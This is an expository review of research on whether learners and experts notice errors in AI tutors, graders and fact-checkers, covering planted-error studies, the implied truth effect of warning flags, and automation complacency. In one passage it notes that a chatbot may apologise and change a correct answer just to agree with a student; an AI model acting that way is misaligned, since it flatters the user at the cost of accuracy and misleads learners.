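Readers with more experience in the subject or in teaching should find errors more easily. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos alone, then saw scores and reasons from EduPanel, an AI system that evaluates such videos, and said how much they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors.

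The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of EduPanel's correct scores, which gives a d' of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They were better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

These rates are disappointing for people who had already judged the same videos. The instructions had also told them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores instead of copying them, and the researchers had removed planted errors that an expert couldn't check from the video. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts had agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores. Someone who accepts a score two points from their own may be reasonably allowing for another opinion, which would be less reasonable with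 an arithmetic error.

Missing the errors did little harm to the experts' own ratings. The experts changed only 21% of their scores where EduPanel's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Most already had a score they were prepared to keep, unlike a student who asks an AI before attempting the problem.

Teaching experience also didn't make up for gaps in subject knowledge. In a video about meiosis, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong stage. EduPanel caught the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

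### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

Relevant knowledge and an answer of one's own don't fully protect a reader from errors in AI reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, using ratings of each candidate and ten past decisions. Everyone made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, the most important of the three factors, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

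Once people had the personality rating, those who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed about 81.5% of the time, whether the reasoning was brief or extensive. The rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the extensive one. Before people had the rating, seeing the reasoning had also increased agreement slightly, which helped them because the AI was then more accurate than they were.

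The effect is modest, and most people still made good use of what they knew. But these participants had committed to a decision before they saw the AI's, knew exactly what it had overlooked, and earned money for being right. A student who works out 96 and then reads a fluent AI solution that gets 100 has less reason to stick with their answer, because nobody has told them whether they or the AI overlooked something.

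## What happens to learning when an error goes unnoticed

Students in a lesson have to fit checking an AI's reasoning around understanding the subject and finishing the exercises, whereas people who judge that reasoning for a researcher have nothing else to do. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied the students' situation by planting errors in a chatbot that people used to learn introductory statistics. The learners reported few of the errors, and those who encountered them got far more practice problems wrong.

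### A statistics lesson with planted errors

The 177 participants were college students and adult learners who worked through practice problems on an online learning site similar to Coursera. They could ask the chatbot for help at any time, read an online textbook or search the web. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, the researchers programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics people were learning. They asked participants to report any problem they noticed, using a button under every response, and offered a small bonus for doing so.

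On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error and ignored the bad advice without pressing the button to report it, so the 15% probably understates how many errors they caught. The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often the errors misled learners. If learners who weren't misled did as well as the group without errors, and misled learners always got the problem wrong, then using the middle of each range, the errors misled learners about 1 − 27.5/63 = 56% of the time. The share would be higher if misled learners sometimes reached the right answer anyway, so the errors probably misled learners more than half of the time.

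The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, and the researchers used statistical models to estimate the errors' effect. Other differences between the groups would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. However, accuracy on practice problems isn't quite the same as learning, because someone who applies the chatbot's wrong method gets the problem wrong even if they forget the method the next day.

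Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability. Self-efficacy may have suffered because learners didn't know the chatbot was at fault and blamed themselves for their poor results.

These learners read a chatbot's answers, not reasoning traces, so the figures may not apply exactly to students who can see an AI's steps. They also had the report button and the bonus to prompt them, and students doing homework usually have neither.

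### Why access to a textbook didn't help

Some participants checked the chatbot's answer against the textbook only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may know too little to notice a conflict, or may already hold the same misconception that appears in the answer.

Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li says chatbots seem competent because they sound eloquent and confident. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. In a later study, covered in the section on designs that keep students checking, Li and colleagues tried making the answers shorter or less certain.

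Lower trust can also make people less accurate, though. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, found that those with more trust were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong but more accurate when it was right. Trusting people seem to accept answers more readily, whether right or wrong. People who knew more about chatbots also did better when the answer was wrong.

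People can miss a false detail even when they know the correct one. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes an experiment by Erickson and Mattson, who asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The participants knew that it was Noah in the Bible, and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be distorted. They still answered such questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. When the false name came at the start of a statement that people had to judge true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%. Students may similarly miss a false premise in an AI's reasoning because they are concentrating on the calculation that follows it.

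Asking the chatbot about a doubtful answer may not show whether it is correct either. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that when a chatbot apologises and changes its answer, students can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or is just agreeing with them.

### Who noticed less and who lost more

People with less experience with chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report the errors. The practice scores of women and of people with less prior knowledge of statistics fell further when they encountered errors.

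The groups that reported fewer errors were not the groups that lost more. Someone can fail to report an error and still lose little, for example by solving the problem with the textbook. Someone else may report errors as often as average but rely heavily on the chatbot for the answers they don't question. The women's larger losses therefore don't show that women were more gullible. These differences are also less certain than the overall drop, because the 177 participants were split in several ways.

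Prior knowledge probably protects people because a learner who already has a sound method can use it even if the chatbot suggests a bad one. Li suggests withholding chatbots while students are first learning a concept and introducing them later in the course, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

An earlier study complicates this advice, because the stronger students in it lost more.

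### When a wrong answer is marked right

In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The students read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what each one did. An AI grader marked each explanation right or wrong, then showed model answers regardless of the mark. On four of the problems, the researchers fixed the marks so that the grader always marked two right and two wrong. Afterwards, students explained slightly altered versions of the same code without feedback.

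The analysis covered 29 students who talked through their work in interviews and 36 who worked alone on an online survey. The table shows the estimated chance that a student explained the altered version correctly:

| First answer and its mark | Interviews | Online survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong, marked right | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
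| Right, marked wrong | 61.7% | 36.3% |

In the survey, which was closer to ordinary homework, approving a wrong answer more than halved the student's chance of getting the next version right. Students whose wrong answers were approved gave 91 wrong answers to the altered problems, and in 55 of these they repeated the original mistake or made more mistakes.

Although the correct answer was on the screen, students spent less time on the feedback when the grader marked a wrong answer right. Several interviewees said they usually skipped the feedback once they saw they were right, and those who read the model answers often decided that their own was "similar". In the survey, students recognised about 75% of their wrong answers when the grader marked them wrong, but only 20% when it marked them right. Even among students who spent the same time on the feedback, those whose wrong answers were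 marked right were less likely to admit a mistake. This suggests that students may miss their errors when a tutor shows a correct solution without pointing out that it contradicts their own.

Students who recognised a wrongly approved answer were more likely to get the altered problem right. This is a correlation, because researchers can't assign students to notice an error or to write a wrong answer. They adjusted for students' grades, confidence and other differences, but could have missed something. The survey may also undercount how often students noticed errors, since 17 of the 36 students admitted they hadn't reported every grading mistake they saw. The researchers left those 17 out when estimating how often people recognised their mistakes.

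When the grader approved a wrong answer, the estimated chance of getting the altered problem right fell more for stronger students in the survey. It fell from 45% to 19% among students who expected an A, and from 24% to 11% among those who expected a B or C. Both groups' chances fell by a little over half, so the stronger students may have lost more percentage points mainly because they started higher. The stronger students were also slightly worse at detecting wrong approvals, perhaps because they were more confident in their answers.

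This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that beginners lost more in the statistics lesson. The statistics chatbot gave learners false information that a knowledgeable person could reject. The grader endorsed a mistake the student had already made, and good general knowledge of the course helps less against an error the student believes. A student who tells an AI that the two price changes cancel, and gets no objection, is closer to the student with the grader.

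The last row of the table shows what can happen when an AI objects to something correct. Interviewees recovered from these false objections, possibly because explaining their thinking made them engage more with the feedback. Survey participants did much worse on the altered problems. But across both groups, in 22 of the 23 wrong answers that followed a false objection, the student still understood the code. Many had reworded their explanation until it was too vague to earn the mark.

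### Why an uncorrected error persists

A student who doesn't know about an error has no reason to correct it. Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test*, cite research in which people who made a mistake on a test and got no correction rarely gave the right answer on a retest. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on learning, tests without feedback strengthen people's memory of what they recall correctly but do nothing for the items they get wrong. A student can therefore practise a lot, become quicker at the parts they understand and keep the same misconception.

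The harm seems to come from leaving an error uncorrected rather than from making it. Metcalfe and colleagues report that studies have mostly contradicted the old fear that making an error makes it stick in memory, provided that people get a correction. In their own study, 175 New York eighth graders preparing for an algebra exam improved about as much from four lessons on their practice-test mistakes as from eight lessons of ordinary teaching.

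False feedback takes away an opportunity for correction. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, asked people general-knowledge questions, then showed them an answer to memorise, which could be true or false. Later, they asked for the factually correct answer. The results of two of their experiments show how much depended on what people had known at the start:

| First answer | Answer shown afterwards | Correct on the final test |
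|---|---|---|
| Right | False | 69% and 87% |
| Wrong | True | 56% and 42% |
| Wrong | False | 2% and 3% |

People who already knew the answer mostly returned to it after seeing a false one. Those who didn't know it almost never got it right afterward. They would probably have done badly with no feedback too, so the false answer didn't necessarily destroy any knowledge. But correct feedback would have taught many of them the answer.

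People who were sure of a wrong answer remembered the answer they saw afterwards, whether true or false, better than people who had been guessing. This normally helps them learn, because a surprising correction is memorable. But if an AI replaces a student's confident mistake with another mistake, the student may remember the new one especially well.

Labeling an answer as false seemed to protect what people already knew. Among people who had first been right and then seen a false answer, 60% of final test answers were correct in an experiment without labels, and 85% were correct in another experiment with them. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it supports flagging false information when a student has to read it.

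Researchers don't know how long an error picked up from an AI lasts. The programming students answered the altered problems in the same session, and the statistics scores come from problems that people solved during the lesson. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite an older experiment on simple tasks in which people failed to learn from inaccurate feedback and didn't start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a study by Yates and Marek in which many biology students left introductory courses with more misconceptions than they had at the start, convinced that they knew enough. So misconceptions can survive months of teaching, but a false statement in one chatbot answer might fade much sooner, especially if a teacher covers the topic the following week.

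### Errors that are too frequent to miss

Obvious errors may do less harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 people to four versions of a mathematics tutor. One group got accurate AI feedback, one got feedback with errors half the time, one got feedback that always contained errors, and one got no feedback. Participants answered the same questions before and after using the tutor.

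People whose feedback was always wrong learned significantly more than people who got no feedback, and so did people whose feedback was always accurate. Those who got constant errors also spent more time and felt more confused than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. Herklotz and colleagues similarly suggest that students may learn more when they confidently recognise faulty feedback, because they spend longer on the question.

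The group whose feedback was wrong half of the time didn't learn significantly more than the group without feedback. This is a reason not to expect students to benefit from an AI's mistakes, though it doesn't prove that mixed feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong. Real tutors are right most of the time, so students have less reason to become suspicious and work the problem out for themselves.

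### Students who ignored good advice

Students don't always accept what an AI tells them. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations that 182 students at one university had with GPT-4 while taking short quizzes in autumn 2023. The quizzes covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. Students ignored correct, relevant advice and got the question wrong in 46 conversations (14.6%). They followed incorrect advice and got it wrong in only 13 (4.1%). The researchers conclude that the students didn't over-rely on the AI.

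The totals are misleading because GPT-4 gave wrong information in only 56 conversations, so students had few chances to follow it. The same data look different as rates:

| What GPT-4 gave the student | Conversations | Student followed it | Costly mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant advice | 212 | 62% | Ignored it and failed: 22% |
| Incorrect advice | 56 | 54% | Followed it and failed: 23% |

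The students made the two harmful mistakes at about the same rate. They also followed incorrect advice almost as often as correct advice, which gives a d' of only about 0.2. By this measure, the students were cautious about GPT-4 but barely able to tell when it was wrong.

The labels may make the advice look worse than it was. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each piece of advice was correct and whether the student followed it. Its labels matched those of human experts in more than 85% of the cases they compared. If it mislabelled even 10% of the advice in this study, about half of the 56 "incorrect" conversations would have contained correct advice. That could explain why students who followed supposedly incorrect advice still got the right answer 17 times out of 30. GPT-4o also labelled advice as incorrect when GPT-4 contradicted itself, though a student could have picked the correct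 version.

The setting also made these students less likely to depend on the AI than the statistics learners were. They had studied with human peers for eight weeks before the researchers replaced those peers with GPT-4 for half an hour. Few knew the tool well, and nearly half used it for only one question. They were well into their courses, so many could attempt the quiz without help. The statistics learners, by contrast, were using the chatbot to learn the material, and its errors concerned what they needed to know.

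The statistics study can make learners seem less vigilant than they were, because it counted those who noticed an error but didn't report it as having missed it. In the quiz study, students who never noticed an error but solved the problem another way counted as not following the advice, which can make them seem more vigilant than they were.

Many quiz students had a different problem. In 66 conversations, they followed correct advice and still got the question wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and was told to divide the heat by the temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. Even a tutor that is always right would have had to check the student's work to prevent this mistake.

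### What people say about checking

In surveys, people describe themselves as fairly careful. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked 1,503 people in the United States an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. About a quarter mentioned comparing the results with other sources.

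This 75% and the 15% chance of reporting an error in the statistics lesson could both be accurate, although some people probably exaggerate how much they check because checking sounds responsible. The 75% includes anyone who checks even one answer in ten, and people can miss a mistake even if they check every answer. The survey also covered adults using AI for all kinds of purposes, who may check a message to a client more carefully than a practice problem.

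How people decide what to check may also explain part of the gap. In the survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they know. The true share could be higher, because people answered in their own words and may not have mentioned it. Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. It also failed for the statistics learners, who didn't open the textbook because nothing seemed wrong.

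Other respondents said checking defeats the purpose of a tool they use to save time. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. Stopping could be sensible if the tool is reliable, but people who rarely notice errors will also think their AI is reliable.

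## What a flag suggests about the claims left unflagged

An AI that flags one false claim can make a student more willing to believe the others. Suppose the web page in the price problem also claims that customers pay less if the shop takes off the discount before adding tax. This is also false, since 100 × 0.8 × 1.1 and 100 × 1.1 × 0.8 both equal 88. The AI flags the claim that the two price changes cancel but not the one about tax. The student might think that an AI careful enough to catch one mistake would have caught the other, and so believe the claim about tax.

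When some claims carry warnings, people believe the unmarked ones more. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Most of the research concerns news headlines.

### What the lack of a flag is worth

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that the effect doesn't require faulty reasoning. In their model, a reader starts with beliefs about whether a headline is true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how likely they are to make a mistake. The reader then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A warning makes the headline less believable. Without a warning, the reader should believe the headline a little more than before, because it may have passed a check, though it may also never have been checked.

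Suppose 20 of every 100 claims a student meets are false, and the AI never flags a true one. A student who believes the AI catches 90% of false claims expects it to flag 18 and miss 2. That leaves 82 unflagged claims, so the chance that any one of them is false is 2/82, or 2.4%. A student who believes the AI catches only half expects 10 false claims among 90 unflagged ones, or 11.1%. In general, if a share q of claims is false and the AI flags a share s of the false ones, the chance that an unflagged claim is false is q(1 − s)/(1 − qs).

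Both figures are below the original 20%, so some extra trust makes sense. This is true whenever the AI flags a larger share of false claims than of true ones. If it flagged half of each, 10 of the 50 unflagged claims would be false, which is still 20%.

Students may overestimate how many false claims the AI catches. If 20% of claims are false and the AI catches half of them, one in nine unflagged claims is false. A student who assumes the AI catches 90% would expect only one in 41. Experience may not correct this mistake, because students see the flags but not the misses. Ten flags in 100 claims could mean that the AI caught 10 of 20 false claims or 10 of 11.

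The catch rate can also change with the request. *Knowing but Not Correcting* reports that GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of false claims presented alone but only 10.0% of those inside a task. At those rates, an unflagged claim in the invented example would have a 0.9% chance of being false if presented alone and an 18.4% chance if it were inside a task. Even if the real gap is smaller, a student who has seen the AI answer direct questions well could trust it far too much during homework.

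### Two experiments with headlines

Pennycook and colleagues first tested their prediction on 5,271 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw six of the 12 false headlines labeled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning that Facebook had introduced after the 2016 US election.

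People rated 22.0% of false headlines as accurate when there were no warnings. When some false headlines carried warnings, people rated 18.7% of the marked ones and 22.9% of the unmarked ones as accurate. The 0.9 percentage point rise for unmarked false headlines is tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the label. Belief in true headlines rose by a similar amount, from 53.0% to 54.2%, and the overall rise for unmarked headlines was unlikely to be due to chance. The warnings made people slightly more willing to believe unmarked headlines but no worse at telling true ones from false ones, since the d' calculated from these rates is about 0.85 in both groups.

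In the second experiment, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. This time the warning was the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and explained what the marks meant. One group saw no marks, and another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows how often people would consider sharing each kind of headline:

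| Headline | No marks | "FALSE" marks only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, marked | – | – | 46.0% |

When other headlines carried warnings, willingness to share unmarked false headlines rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. Of the people who saw those warnings, 38.3% said afterwards that they thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, although the instructions had explained that some were unchecked. People also care about how a post will make them look, so their willingness to share a headline doesn't necessarily mean they believe it.

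On average, the extra willingness to share was reasonable. For the group with only "FALSE" marks, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines (80%) were true, compared with 50% of headlines for the group without marks. But the same inference also made people more willing to share the four false headlines that had no warning.

Whether warnings do more good than harm depends on what share of false claims they cover. In this experiment, a warning reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, while the lack of one increased it by 6.4. If those effects stayed constant, warnings would have to cover more than 6.4/(13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%, of false headlines to reduce their sharing overall. Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third. But the effects probably wouldn't stay constant, because readers who know that fact-checkers check few headlines should learn little from a missing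 warning.

### Marking the claims that pass

One possible remedy, based on the model, is to mark true claims as well. If fact-checkers mark everything they check, an unmarked headline is one nobody has checked, so the lack of a mark is no longer evidence that it is true.

The "TRUE" marks removed the effect. Only 16.0% of the people who saw them thought that fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, and willingness to share unmarked false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the level without any marks. The model predicts no change from that level, so something besides perceived accuracy probably affected people's choices. But people also became less willing to share unmarked true headlines.

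If an AI also marked the claims it had checked and found true, students could have fewer left to check themselves. Suppose an AI checks half of the 100 claims in the earlier example and correctly finds 10 false and 40 true. If it flags only the false claims, the student has 90 left to check, 10 of them false. If it also marks the 40 true ones, the student has only 50 left to check, including the same 10 false claims.

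This works only if the marks are reliable. *HoT* (2025) has a model highlight the facts from the question that it uses in its reasoning, and warns that the highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the paper had another model rate its confidence in each highlight. That model gave a high rating to 79.2% of the highlights in correct answers, but also to 73.0% of those in incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct and all have equally many highlights, a high rating raises the chance that the answer is correct from 50% to only 52%. A low rating is more informative and reduces the chance to about 30%. A student who took a high rating as proof that the highlight had been checked would be worse off than one who ignored high ratings.

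### Mixed results in later studies

The closest later test used a different kind of label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts, half of them with AI-generated images. Some people saw "AI-Generated" labels on the AI-generated images, and the rest saw no labels. The people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made photographs. Their sensitivity (d') was also slightly lower, 0.41 compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels.

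Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the lack of a label as a sign that a claim was true, even though the labels described only where the image came from. This implied truth effect should also have increased belief in true claims with unlabelled photographs, but the study found no such increase. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover when they tested AI labels on headlines. The image labels may instead have distracted people from older tricks, such as real photographs with false captions.

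Warnings sometimes make people more sceptical of accurate information as well as false information. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes research by Clayton and colleagues in which general warnings about false news reduced belief in true news too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

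Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 4,927 US adults, who trusted an AI search answer less when coloured highlights showed which parts the model was unsure about. They also spent less time evaluating the answer, so their distrust didn't lead to more careful reading. Because participants rated each answer as a whole, the experiment can't show whether they trusted the unhighlighted passages more or less.

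These results needn't contradict the implied truth effect, because a flag is evidence about the source as well as the checker. In the invented example, suppose the flag leads the student to think that 40% of the web page's claims are false, up from 20%. If the AI catches half of the false claims, then out of every 100 claims, 80 are unflagged and 20 of those are false. An unflagged claim now has a 25% chance of being false, so the student should trust it less than before seeing the flag. If the AI catches 90%, the chance is only 6.3%, and the student should trust it more.

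It therefore matters whose mistake the AI flags. The highlights in Li and Aral's experiment marked weaknesses in the AI's own answer, which gave people a reason to doubt the AI. When the AI flags a web page instead, the student has a reason to doubt the page but may see the AI as more competent. But in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had rated a model's accuracy as low trusted it more after seeing that its factuality scores had correctly flagged its own errors.

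The effect may also occur within a single text. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online writing. One user remarked that people might assume the passages without highlights were fine. This is only one person's guess, but reading a partly highlighted text is closer to reading AI reasoning than judging separate headlines is.

### AI fact-checkers

In an early experiment with discouraging results, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check 40 political headlines, half of them false (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

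The study had 2,159 US participants, some of whom judged whether the headlines were accurate. The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's assessments than among people who saw only the headlines, with an uncertainty range from a 10-point fall to a 0.9-point rise. The study therefore found no improvement in discernment, even though ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines.

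Human-written fact checks raised discernment by 18 points. DeVerna and colleagues collected those responses about a year later, so the comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect. Still, most of the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, which the human fact checks clearly confirmed and ChatGPT usually didn't. This also suggests that confirming true claims matters.

Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Participants had seen ChatGPT call many headlines false, so they may have taken "unsure" as mild approval. That would have been a good guess, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts every "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. But a reader who rejected the headlines that ChatGPT called false and believed the rest would have been right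 about 34 of the 40, or 85%.

This explanation is uncertain because the rise depends on only two headlines. If people had taken "unsure" as approval, belief in the 13 true headlines with that verdict should have risen too, but DeVerna and colleagues report no such rise.

A test with a newer model had better results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search left- or right-leaning news sites. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. When the chatbots were right, average trust in true headlines rose by about one point on a five-point scale, and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8.

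When these chatbots called a false headline "unverifiable", trust in it fell by 0.49 points in one experiment and 0.66 in the other, the opposite of what happened with ChatGPT 3.5. He and colleagues suggest that their overall results differed from the earlier study's because their chatbots could search the web, the headlines were recent and people could ask follow-up questions. An explicit "unverifiable" label may also be harder to mistake for approval than a paragraph of hedging.

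When the newer chatbots were wrong, they still misled people. Trust in a true headline fell by about one point when a chatbot called it false, and trust in a false headline rose by 0.27 to 0.45 points when a chatbot called it true. An AI tutor that marked claims as verified could mislead students in the same way. In both studies the AI gave some verdict on every headline, so neither shows what people infer when an AI doesn't comment on a claim.

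### From headlines to AI reasoning

The model applies to a reasoning trace as well as to a page of headlines. A student who sees a flag learns that the AI sometimes checks claims, but usually doesn't know which ones it checked. If the student believes the claim about tax because the AI didn't flag it, they make what automation researchers call an omission error: failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not report it.

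The effect could be stronger with a trace than with headlines. Most people know that fact-checkers can't examine every headline, but a student who pastes a whole web page into a chatbot may assume that the AI has checked every line. The AI may also use an unflagged claim in its trace. If it advises the customer to ask for the discount before tax because that is cheaper, it endorses the false claim, which is closer to stamping the claim "TRUE" than to leaving it unmarked.

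There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. A flag that tests one claim using a price of 100 shows the student how to test the next one, while a "FALSE" stamp on a political headline doesn't show how to test a claim. The flag may also make the student distrust the rest of the web page.

If a student sees only a summary of the trace, a missing flag should count for less as evidence that a claim is true. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false and the AI flags 90% of the false ones, but the summary keeps only half of those flags. The student then sees 9 flags, and 11 of the 91 unflagged claims are false. An unflagged claim therefore has a 12.1% chance of being false, about five times the 2.4% for a reader of the full trace.

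The studies of headlines measured what people believed, trusted or would share, mostly within a few minutes. A student has to use a claim in a problem and may remember it for much longer. No published experiment seems to have tested the implied truth effect with students reading AI reasoning.

Researchers could test this by having students read a page of true and false claims, followed by an AI's reasoning about a problem based on the page. For every student, the reasoning would use the same true claim and the same false claim without comment. One group would see no flags, another would see flags on most of the other false claims, and a third would see those flags plus marks on the true claims that the AI had checked.

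The researchers would record whether students tested the two uncommented claims, then ask the students how likely each one was to be true. A week later, the students would solve similar problems without the AI. The experiment would use many pairs of claims so that its result wouldn't depend on one or two, as the result for ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts did. For some students, the two uncommented claims would come from a different page than the flagged ones, which would help separate trust in the AI from distrust of the page.

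In the headline experiment, warnings raised sharing from 29.8% to 36.2%. If flags raised belief in the uncommented false claim by the same amount, researchers would need about 840 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each student judged several such claims.

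## Whether experiencing AI failures makes people check

ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes, and teachers can repeat it. Experiments on automation suggest that people check a system much more after seeing it fail than after being warned that it can. But they seem to learn mainly to check for the kind of failure they saw, and some also reject an AI's good advice after seeing it make errors.

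### Complacency and the errors it causes

Automation researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system too little because it seems reliable. A typical example is a pilot who trusts the autopilot so much that they stop monitoring it. Complacency can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the system didn't report, or commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice although it is wrong. Mosier and Skitka studied both errors in the 1990s and called them automation bias.

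A single miss by an AI can cause both omission and commission errors. In the price problem, a student makes an omission error if they believe the web page because the AI didn't flag it, and a commission error if they hand in 110 because the AI calculated it.

### Warnings compared with experience

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed visible for only 10 seconds, so the researchers could record what every student had looked at. The students also had two small side tasks.

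The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, the researchers introduced the aid, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half of the students used an aid that worked perfectly. The other students used one that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and gave a wrong diagnosis of the 14th. The analysis covered 23 students:

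| | Warned only | Warned, and experienced two misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no problem | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The difference at the first miss is large, although the percentages represent only 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. By the second miss the difference had disappeared, probably because the students who had only received a warning had now experienced a miss too, and they seem to have learned from it what they hadn't learned from the warning.

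Seeing the AI miss misleading information didn't protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had also checked earlier diagnoses about equally, looking at around 60% of the readings needed to verify each one. Students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at 49% of those readings on average, compared with 89% for students who rejected it.

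### A lesson limited to one kind of failure

A companion experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in 2006 had the opposite result. According to Bahner and colleagues, participants who got some wrong diagnoses from the aid during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning. But they didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no problem.

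Together, the experiments suggest that people learn which part of a system to doubt. This can be sensible. The students who experienced misses had seen the aid correctly diagnose every fault it detected, so they had evidence against its alarms but not its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to tell functions apart in this way, but recommend that training include failures of every function.

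The evidence for such a specific lesson is weaker than the neat pattern suggests. The 2008 experiment had 23 participants, so it could reliably detect only very large effects on how people checked diagnoses (about 1.2 standard deviations). The 2006 experiment's finding about monitoring came from an exploratory analysis. An earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust did spread from one function of a system to another.

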